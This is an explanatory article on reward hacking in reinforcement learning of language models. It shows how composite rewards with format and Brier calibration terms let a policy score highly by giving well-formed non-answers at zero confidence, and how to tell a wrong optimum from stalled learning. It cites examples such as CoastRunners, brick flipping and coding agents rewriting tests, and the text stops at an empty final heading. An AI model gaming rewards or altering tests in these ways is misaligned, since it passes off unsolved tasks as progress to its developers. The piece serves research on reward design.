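# Reward hacking through easy reward components: how a policy collects format and calibration reward without solving the task

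## What a composite reward is, and how most of it can be earned without the task

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have long used this method for games and robots, and now also use it to produce reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer.

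Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. A simple form of it can occur even when the scoring program has no bugs. Many training runs add a score for solving the task to scores for format, stated confidence, length or conduct. If the task is hard and the other scores are easy to earn, a system can collect most of the total reward without solving the task.

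### Policies, rollouts and the policy gradient

A policy is the rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs. A language model is a policy whose input is a prompt and whose weights determine how probable each possible response is. A rollout is one sampled response or, for an agent that acts over many steps, such as a program that searches the web before it answers, one full attempt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training loop in which the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser changes the weights a little, often over thousands or millions of batches. The scorer can be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a short program that compares the final answer with a known one. Researchers call training with such a program reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

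The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) writes for language models as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, and $R$ the reward. Calculus gives no slope for a checker that returns 0 or 1, so the optimiser cannot ask how a small change in the answer would have changed the score. But the probability that the policy assigns to each response does vary smoothly with the weights, and policy gradient methods work through that. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, samples a response and moves the weights in the direction

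$$\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes this response more probable. The bracketed term determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The baseline $b(x)$ is ideally the average reward that the policy currently gets on this prompt. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy. Without it, if all rewards were positive, the algorithm would push up the probability of every response it sampled, including bad ones, and the policy would learn only from differences in the size of the pushes.

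The difference between a rollout's reward and the baseline is its advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the baseline from other rollouts on the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses, scores each one, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used groups of 16 to train the reasoning model of that name. GRPO also clips each update, so that one batch cannot change the policy's probabilities too far.

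If one of five responses to a question is right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = +2$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.2)/0.4 = -0.5$. If all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

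GRPO has two limitations that matter for rewards with several parts. First, it learns only from the responses the policy samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a confidence value the policy never states in a rollout never earns a reward, so training cannot reinforce it. Second, standard GRPO computes one advantage for the whole rollout, and every token (a word or word fragment) shares it, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes. When a response with poor reasoning earns a high total reward because its last line was well judged, the update also makes the poor reasoning more likely.

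### Why designers add further terms

The main term of a reward is the part that scores whether the policy solved the task. Designers usually add other terms, mostly for good reasons.

The first is mechanical, because a checking program has to find the answer before it can check it. DeepSeek-AI therefore required the model to put the final answer to a mathematical problem in a fixed place, such as a box, and added a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags. The total reward weighted accuracy and format equally. A later training stage added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because the model had been mixing languages. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people found the result easier to read. The combination of accuracy and format rewards spread quickly. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025),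 a survey of reward design, lists systems for logic puzzles and image tasks that use it.

A reward for correctness alone also ignores how confident the model is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance as little as a confident error. Guessing carries no penalty under such a reward, and a policy trained on it tends towards overconfidence. To correct this, they have the model state its confidence alongside its answer, and they score that number too. For agents that use tools, each web search or code run takes time and money, so a designer may also want to subtract a little reward for every call.

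The result is a composite reward, usually a weighted sum. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, describe this as the dominant practical approach and write it as

$$R(o, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k R_k(o, q),$$

with one weight $w_k$ for each of the $N$ scores that an output $o$ earns on a query $q$. Every part other than the main term is an auxiliary term. An auxiliary term is an easy term if a policy can maximise it without solving the task. Format is the plainest case, since the tags can enclose nonsense. A penalty on tool calls is easy as well: the policy that never calls a tool pays nothing. A designer can also make an auxiliary term hard, for instance by counting tool calls only on the attempts that succeed.

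Format reward can rise sharply while correctness reward barely changes. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, with GRPO on summed rewards. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of outputs in the required format rose from 37% to 77%, while the share of correct answers went from 27.2% to 27.9%. Accuracy did not fall, but almost none of the large increase in total reward came from more correct answers.

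### Calibration and the Brier score

It is less obvious that a reward for honest confidence can be an easy term, and seeing why takes a definition. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. For a model that states a confidence $q$ with each answer, let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration then means

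$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid q = v] = v \quad \text{for every } v \in [0, 1],$$

or in words: of the answers that come with confidence $v$, a share $v$ are right.

Calibration is a property of many answers together, and a reward has to score them one at a time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, does this with the squared difference $(q - a)^2$. Lower is better. A right answer at confidence 0.9 scores 0.01, and a wrong answer at confidence 0.9 scores 0.81. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier score is

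$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right-hand side measures dishonesty or poor self-knowledge, and it vanishes when $q = p$. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even then. It is largest at $p = 1/2$ and falls to zero both at $p = 1$, where the answer is sure to be right, and at $p = 0$, where it is sure to be wrong.

A policy can earn a perfect Brier score by answering every question correctly with full confidence. It can also earn one by answering every question wrongly with zero confidence, which takes no skill. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) likewise note in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that a model is perfectly calibrated but useless if it always answers incorrectly with zero confidence.

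### A worked example

Suppose a model has to return an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, each in its own marked field. Its reward has three terms:

1. Format: 1 if both fields are present and readable, otherwise 0.
2. Correctness: 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0. This is the main term.
3. Calibration: $1 - (q - a)^2$, that is, 1 minus the Brier score.

The maximum is 3. For well-formed outputs at the extremes of confidence, the terms add up as follows.

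| Output | Format | Correctness | Calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right, confidence 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, confidence 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, confidence 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, points out this overlap in the plain sum of correctness and Brier terms, where the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one.

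Now compare three policies. The give-up policy returns a well-formed non-answer, or any wrong answer, with confidence 0. It lands in the third row every time:

$$1 + 0 + \big(1 - (0-0)^2\big) = 2.$$

That is two thirds of the maximum, for a policy that never has to read the question.

The second policy makes a real attempt. It is right 20% of the time and always states confidence 1. One output in five earns 3 and the other four earn 1, so its average is

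$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4.$$

A policy that always states confidence 1 and is right 20% of the time earns 1 for format, 0.2 for correctness and 0.2 for calibration. Its total of 1.4 is 0.6 less than the total for a policy that has no skill and always gives up. It would have to be right half the time to match that policy.

The third policy gives the same answers as the second, still right 20% of the time, and states a confidence of 0.2. When it is right, its confidence is off by 0.8, so the calibration term pays $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ and the total is 2.36. When it is wrong, its confidence is off by 0.2, the calibration term pays $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$, and the total is 1.96. The average is

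$$0.2 \times 2.36 + 0.8 \times 1.96 = 0.472 + 1.568 = 2.04.$$

The reward has gone up by 0.64, but the policy answers no more questions correctly than before. If it had kept stating confidence 1, it would have had to raise its accuracy from 20% to 52% to gain as much. Honest confidence is worth having, and the designer asked for it, but anyone who watches only the total reward may mistake this steep improvement for progress on the task.

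Suppose a GRPO group of five rollouts contains no right answer. Four rollouts state confidence 1 and earn 1 each, and the fifth gives up and earns 2. The mean reward is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the rollout that gave up gets an advantage of $+2$ and the others get $-0.5$. In the earlier group, where only correctness counted, the single right answer got the same $+2$ and the four wrong answers got the same $-0.5$.

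The "two thirds" figure depends on where the reward scale starts, and it does not affect training. Damani and colleagues use $a - (q - a)^2$ for correctness and calibration together, without the added 1. On that scale, with the format point also left out, the give-up policy earns 0, the overconfident one $-0.6$ and the honest one 0.04. Each figure is 2 lower than before, so the gaps between them are the same. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any constant that every rollout receives, so the policy update depends on the differences in reward between rollouts.

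### The same three terms in real systems

The example is simple, but it is close to what researchers train on. Rodriguez and Rohrbach train language models to state confidences that a user can rely on when deciding which answers to accept. Their reward begins with the same three parts. In the notation of the example, with $f$ for the format score, it is

$$R = w_1 f + w_2\, a + w_3 \big(1 - (q - a)^2\big) + \dots,$$

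where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the weights, $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The terms behind the dots reward confidences that are varied and that fall on the right side of an acceptance threshold. Damani and colleagues, whose method this one extends, likewise add a format reward in training, with the same weight as the calibration reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also takes a weighted sum of correctness, format and a Brier-based score, together with a further term for whether the stated confidence matches the model's own.

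Rodriguez and Rohrbach use different weights from the example, with 0.5 for format, 0.5 for the answer and only 0.1 for the Brier term. On these three terms alone, the give-up policy earns $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ of a possible 1.1. The overconfident policy that is right 20% of the time earns $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.62$, slightly more than the give-up policy, whereas under equal weights it earned far less. The honest policy earns 0.684. The small weight on calibration looks deliberate. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that careless increases in the threshold-based confidence rewards can produce a model that "learns to give terrible answers with confidence 0". They mention this as a remark on tuning and give no figures, so how often it happens, and at what weights, remains open.

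With equal weights, the give-up policy scores 2, more than the overconfident attempt (1.4) but slightly less than the honest attempt (2.04). A policy that solved everything would score 3. Damani and colleagues prove that a correctness term plus a Brier term, in the right proportion, gives the most reward to the answer most likely to be right. A model that gives up under such a reward has got stuck in training below the best possible score. Under other weights or another scoring rule, giving up might itself earn the best score. The two cases look alike, with tidy outputs, confidence near zero and few right answers, but they need different fixes, so it is important to work out which one applies to a given composite reward.

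## A reward with the wrong optimum, and a learner that stops short of the right one

Two faults can produce a policy that collects the easy rewards without solving the task. In the first, the reward has the wrong optimum. The policy that maximises total reward does not solve the task, so even perfect training would not produce a policy that does. In the second, stalled learning, the reward-maximising policy does solve the task, but training settles on a worse one.

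Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected composite reward of a policy $\pi$, and $M(\pi)$ its expected score on the main term alone. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises $J$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training produces. In both cases, $M(\hat\pi)$ is low. If the reward has the wrong optimum, $M(\pi^*)$ is also low. If learning stalls before reaching the right optimum, $M(\pi^*)$ is high and $J(\hat\pi) < J(\pi^*)$.

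A training curve does not distinguish a reward with the wrong optimum from a learner that stopped short of the right one, because it shows only the reward the policy earned. Telling them apart requires knowing what a policy that training never found would have earned.

The difference matters because a remedy for one fault can make the other worse. Longer training and wider exploration can free a stalled learner, but if the optimum is wrong, they bring the policy closer to behaviour that nobody wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the reward, while a poorer algorithm may miss it and end up closer to what the designer intended.

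### Two tests

If an ideal optimiser with unlimited search would still collect format and calibration reward without solving the task, the reward has the wrong optimum. If it would solve the task instead, learning has stalled.

For language models, a designer can often tell whether the reward has the wrong optimum or the learner has stopped short of the right one by scoring a few outputs by hand, without training anything. In the worked example with three equal terms, no wrong answer earns more than 2 of the possible 3, so an ideal optimiser would answer every question correctly, and a policy that gives up has stalled. Some questions, such as the result of a future coin toss, have answers that no policy could know. On those, even an ideal optimiser would state low confidence, and the designer should want it to.

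In control tasks the best possible behaviour is much harder to know. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task that many researchers had studied without finding the optimum. A stronger optimiser then found a cartwheeling motion that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

A more practical check compares two scores. One is the best score available to a policy that ignores the question. The other is the score of an honest attempt at the skill the model has now. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ and states exactly that confidence. Under the three equal terms its expected total is

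$$1 + p + \big(1 - p(1-p)\big) = 2 + p^2.$$

The give-up policy earns 2, so the honest attempt always earns $p^2$ more. At 50% accuracy the difference is 0.25. At 20% it is 0.04, at 5% it is 0.0025, and at 1% it is 0.0001. The optimum is right at every skill level, but a weak model gets very little extra reward for trying.

Another policy that ignores the question can sometimes earn more than the give-up policy. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where each letter is right equally often, a policy that always answers B with confidence 0.25 earns $2 + 0.25^2 = 2.0625$, which is more than an honest model with 20% accuracy gets on open questions. The designer should therefore look for the best policy that ignores the question for their data, including constant answers and the most common answer in the training set.

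The two tests can disagree. If we halve the weight on correctness in the same example and keep the other terms unchanged, a right answer with full confidence earns 2.5 and the give-up policy still earns 2, so an ideal optimiser would solve the task. But an honest attempt at 20% accuracy earns $1 + 0.1 + 0.84 = 1.94$, less than giving up. At accuracy $p$, an honest attempt earns $2 - 0.5p + p^2$, which is below 2 whenever $0 < p < 0.5$. If training ends at the give-up policy, this is stalled learning by definition, since a better policy exists. The cause is still the choice of weights, but a designer who ran only the first test would have judged the reward sound.

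Small leads are also fragile, because when several actions have nearly equal value, a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to another (Xu, 2025, *The Policy Cliff*). Xu interprets many known failures of language models as rational responses to incomplete rewards, and calls this pattern the "clever slacker". The analysis concerns optimal policies, so it applies to rewards with the wrong optimum and cannot explain a model that fails even though its reward has the right one.

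### What "hackable" means, and what it leaves out

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected total reward that a policy earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

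A pair of rewards is hackable if some change improves the policy under one reward and worsens it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Usually one is the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the other is the proxy used in training.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair. If it gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but lower under the owner's reward. Cleaning the whole house also gets the maximum score under the attic-only proxy, so a pair can be hackable even when one of the proxy's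 optimal policies does everything the owner wants.

The composite reward with three equal terms is hackable in the same sense. Moving from the overconfident policy to the give-up policy raises the total reward, $J_2$, from 1.4 to 2 but lowers accuracy, $J_1$, from 20% to zero. However, the best policy under this reward answers everything correctly.

Nearly every pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if $\Pi$ contains an open set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in $\Pi$ identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same score. An open set here is roughly a region of policies in which every action probability can shift slightly in any direction that keeps the total at 1.

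For a single prompt, the expected reward is the sum over outputs of probability times reward, so it is linear in the probabilities. Each of the two rewards therefore has a direction of steepest increase, and unless these directions coincide, some small shift in the probabilities raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Language models produce their outputs with graded probabilities, so any auxiliary term that changes the ranking of policies makes the composite reward hackable with respect to the main term. Considering only policies that already score close to the composite reward's maximum does not prevent this, because that set also contains an open set of policies.

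Skalse and colleagues showed that finite sets of policies, by contrast, always allow some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line.

Skalse and colleagues deliberately leave the learning process out of their definition. They use "optimising" to mean running a search that tends towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum. They assume nothing about the route the search takes, because the results of deep reinforcement learning are hard to predict and often suboptimal. Their definition therefore depends only on whether a harmful step exists somewhere, not on whether the proxy's best policy is harmful or how likely training is to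 take that step. As a result, it cannot distinguish a wrong optimum from stalled learning.

They also note that many known cases of reward hacking are not optimal under the proxy, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to hacking in five.

A narrower definition comes closer to the ideal-optimiser test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition for a hackable proxy as

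$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ the proxy, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ the proxy's optimal policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it perfectly leaves the designer worse off than before. This singles out wrong optima, but it sets a low bar. If the optimal policy perfected its format and kept the accuracy it started with, the condition would not count it as hacking, even though the training had achieved nothing on the task.

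Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, come closest to formalising the whole distinction. They describe two ways a proxy can do harm in policy gradient training by rewarding a bad output too highly. If the proxy rewards the bad output more than the best one, maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking. If it rewards the bad output less than the best one but above the policy's current average reward, and the policy is more likely to produce the bad output than the best one, training can stall around the bad output. They prove, for a simplified model with exact gradients, that this delay can be arbitrarily long.

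In the worked example, the reward has the right optimum, but the learner can stop short of it. The overconfident policy averages 1.4, a well-formed wrong answer with zero confidence earns 2, and a confident right answer earns 3. If the model is more likely to produce the zero-confidence wrong answer than the right one, training can stall at a reward of 2.

Shang and colleagues also produced a stall in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. Both versions have the same best policy. When the model initially followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, it tended to learn only the easier instruction with partial credit, but both with the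 all-or-nothing reward. In some further runs, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Tampering, a faulty main term and the cold start

Three other problems can produce similar symptoms. One is reward tampering, in which the agent corrupts the process that generates the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes coding agents that rewrite tests in this category. A policy that collects format and calibration reward does not alter the scorer, and it receives exactly the reward that the published rules specify. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and point out that a reward function could in principle penalise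 it if the state of the environment recorded its effects.

The main reward term can also be wrong. Shang and colleagues note that checkers for mathematical answers sometimes misread the answer and usually ignore the intermediate steps. Unit tests for code are never complete. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. When the main term is faulty in this way, the score for the task itself rises while the task remains unsolved. When a policy instead collects its reward from easy terms, the main term is correctly low, but the other terms outweigh it or divert training from it.

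In a cold start, the policy almost never solves the task, so the main reward term is nearly always zero and gives no direction. This can happen without any auxiliary terms. Designers often add easy terms to escape a cold start, but the policy may then learn only those terms. Removing an easy term and training again can show whether it is responsible for the failure. If the policy still learns nothing, the cold start did not depend on that term.

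### The distinction applied to control tasks

The best-known examples of misdirected rewards come from simulated robots and games. Judging by their reward terms, these examples seem to illustrate more than one fault, although people usually describe them as illustrating the same one.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on this score, expecting high scores to go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

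That last comparison shows more clearly than the 20% figure that the reward has the wrong optimum. Human players may play badly, but if no ordinary completion of the course can match the loop's score, an ideal optimiser would not complete the course in the ordinary way either. The agent's loop need not be the best policy, since some mixture of looping and finishing might score higher.

The boat is an imperfect model for composite rewards, though. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward (a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn) that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so the boat is closer to a case with no main reward term than to one where the policy collected an easy term instead of the main one.

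In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider first to balance and then to reach a goal. Randløv's Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes the balancing half. The agent's only reward was a penalty when the bicycle fell. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Every path that avoids a fall is equally good under this reward, so a rider that went round in circles would have solved the task as set.

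In the well-known account of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, an early reward function rewarded moving towards the goal but did not penalize moving away, and the bicycle rode in circles near its starting point. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) mentions an earlier reinforcement learning rider that still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides, but this alone does not show whether the reward or the learning was at fault.

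Riding in circles may not have maximised the reward, though most retellings assume it did. As a rough calculation, suppose the rider earns one point for each metre gained on a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle 30 metres across, each lap is about 94 metres long and earns 30 points, all on the half that leads towards the goal. Circling therefore earns roughly a third of a point per metre ridden, while riding straight at the goal earns a full point per metre until the bicycle arrives. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, circling overtakes the direct ride only after about 3,100 metres, and later still if arrival earns a bonus.

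An ideal optimiser would therefore ride towards the goal at the full rate, rather than circle at the start, and only then choose between arriving and looping just short of it. Looping earns more reward if there is no time limit and later rewards are not discounted, which makes the optimum wrong, while arriving earns more if the episode is short or the reward for reaching the goal is large. In either case, circling near the start suggests that the learner had stopped short of the optimum. Penalising each metre lost at the same rate as each metre gained is rewarded removes the net gain from every loop, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

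In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps. The published reward gave 0.125 when the fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 when the arm held the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1.00 when the bricks were stacked. A fuller version added smooth terms for the remaining distance.

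While they were designing the reward, the agent flipped the brick over because they had computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on it. They mention this in only part of one sentence in their paper, and don't give the reward weights or say how often it happened. If stacking still earned four times as much reward as grasping, an ideal optimiser would have stacked the bricks, and the flip came from both stalled learning and a faulty auxiliary term.

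Krakovna and colleagues give a different account, in which the reward was the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. If that was the whole reward and the bricks were equally tall, flipping would have earned at least as much reward as stacking, since either one raises the bottom face by the height of a brick. The optimum would then have been wrong, because stacking would have earned nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification, not to a flaw in the algorithm. That is true of the brick if their description of the reward is right, but the original paper does not settle the question. The games site Kotaku quotes an earlier post in which Krakovna reserved the term specification gaming for clear hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions", and flipping the brick could be either.

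The same paper contains better evidence, which the retellings leave out. With a reward for stacking alone, the arm learned nothing, which is a cold-start failure. With rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking, it learned to grasp but got no further. Stacking still earned the most reward, so learning had stalled. Popov and colleagues then kept the reward terms but started some training episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Results improved under every reward that included an intermediate term, and some controllers solved the full task even with rewards for grasping and stacking only. If the optimum had been wrong, there would have been no reason to expect better starting positions to help.

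They also saw an agent that did not stack the bricks because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. At the published rates, stacking earns more. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25 points. If the agent lets go, earns nothing for 10 steps and then has the bricks stacked for the other 90, it earns 90 points. Unless the algorithm discounted later rewards very steeply, or the weights at that stage were quite different, the agent had stopped just short of a large gain.

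Engineers who train simulated walkers often reward forward speed, penalize effort and add a survival bonus for each step the walker stays up. A common complaint is that the walker stands still and collects the bonus. No single experiment defines this case, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that, per step, the survival bonus is 1 point, the reward for walking at normal speed is another point, and the effort penalty for walking is 0.1 points. An episode ends after 1,000 steps or at the first fall.

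Standing still then earns 1,000 points, and steady walking earns 1,900. An untrained walker that sets off at full speed and falls after 50 steps earns 95. An ideal optimiser would walk, so a walker that stands still has stopped improving before reaching the optimum. It stands still because nearly everything it can try at first ends in a fall and loses it the rest of the bonus.

A walker that never falls collects the same survival bonus as one that stands still, so the bonus alone does not make standing optimal. Standing would be optimal if the effort penalty for walking were 1.2 points per step, because walking would then earn 800 points against 1,000 for standing. It would also be optimal if even the best gait led to a fall after 400 steps on average, because walking would then earn 760. In both cases the walker would stand still as before, but more training would no longer help, and the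 designer would have to change the reward.

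## Why training takes the easy term first and can stall there

A simulated walker that stands still could earn more reward by walking, but training does not teach it to walk. Language models get stuck in a similar way. The cause is how a policy gradient turns the rewards of sampled outputs into updates.

### A term counts only where rollouts differ on it

Suppose a policy samples eight answers to one question. All eight are wrong and five are well-formed, and the reward gives one point for format and one for correctness. Five rollouts then earn 1 and three earn 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$, so GRPO computes the advantages

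$$\frac{1 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx +0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx -1.29.$$

The differences in reward between rollouts come entirely from format. No rollout reached a right answer, so the correctness term adds zero to every reward. The update would be the same if the designer had left that term out or had made a right answer worth 100 points.

Scaling up the whole reward does not help either. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves GRPO training essentially unchanged under AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size. The proof assumes that the objective has no penalty for drifting away from a reference model and that a small stabilising constant in the optimiser stays negligible.

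Fontana and colleagues also point out a bias in standard GRPO that may affect whether a policy gives up. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so when all eight rollouts share an opening and have equal weight, their contributions to its update cancel. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which gives short outputs with a positive advantage more influence over the shared opening. Well-formed non-answers are usually short, so this weighting could tilt training towards them, although they do not examine that case.

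A term is reachable if the current policy samples outputs that score differently on it often enough to guide the updates. If the policy gets the format right 62.5% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight samples contain both well-formed and malformed outputs. If it answers correctly 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a right answer, and at 0.1% fewer than 1% do. Reachability depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a term can be reachable for one model but not another.

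### Learning speed depends on how often success already occurs

Rare success slows learning even without bad luck in sampling. To see this, suppose the algorithm knows the exact expected gradient. The policy has two possible outcomes, success with probability $p$ and reward 1, and failure with reward 0. Language models produce probabilities with a softmax function, which turns adjustable scores called logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. With two outcomes, only the difference $\theta$ between the logits matters, and

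$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{(1 + e^{-\theta})^2} = p(1-p).$$

The expected reward is $p$, so $p(1-p)$ is also the gradient of the reward. The factor $p$ is how often the policy succeeds, and $1-p$ is how far a success scores above the average. The gradient is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time, and about 0.001 at 0.1%. If the success rate starts at a small value $p_0$, the time to reach 50% is roughly proportional to $1/p_0$.

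The same formula applies to format, with the probability of a well-formed output in place of $p$. Suppose format starts at 62.5% and correctness at 1%, both are worth one point, and neither affects the other. By the time format reaches 90%, correctness has risen only to about 1.1%. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which gives rare successes more weight, but once the policy averages fewer than one success per group, correctness still rises at a speed roughly proportional to $p$.

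With more than two possible outputs, they also compete with one another. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for a single prompt, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of output $a$, $r(a)$ its reward and $J$ the current average reward:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big).$$

A common output that scores slightly above average can therefore gain faster than a rare output that scores far above average. In their example, three outputs earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If they start with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, then under the formula the best output's logit rises more than five times as fast as the runner-up's, and the policy converges quickly. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the runner-up's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best output's, and training takes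 a very different path.

Mei and colleagues prove that training still reaches the best policy in the end. Their result assumes exact gradients and a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every output. For a single prompt with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in reward after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\, t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point in training. If $c$ is 0.1%, this bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after ten million steps. Actual training may be faster, because this is an upper bound.

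Another of their examples shows that some dependence on the best output's probability is unavoidable. A policy chooses among three outputs with rewards 5, 4 and 4, and their probabilities are $2\epsilon$, $1/2 - 2\epsilon$ and $1/2$. For small $\epsilon$, the policy's expected reward is almost a full point below the maximum, but the gradient has length at most $3\epsilon$, so the policy is on a plateau.

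### How learning to give up can make right answers rarer

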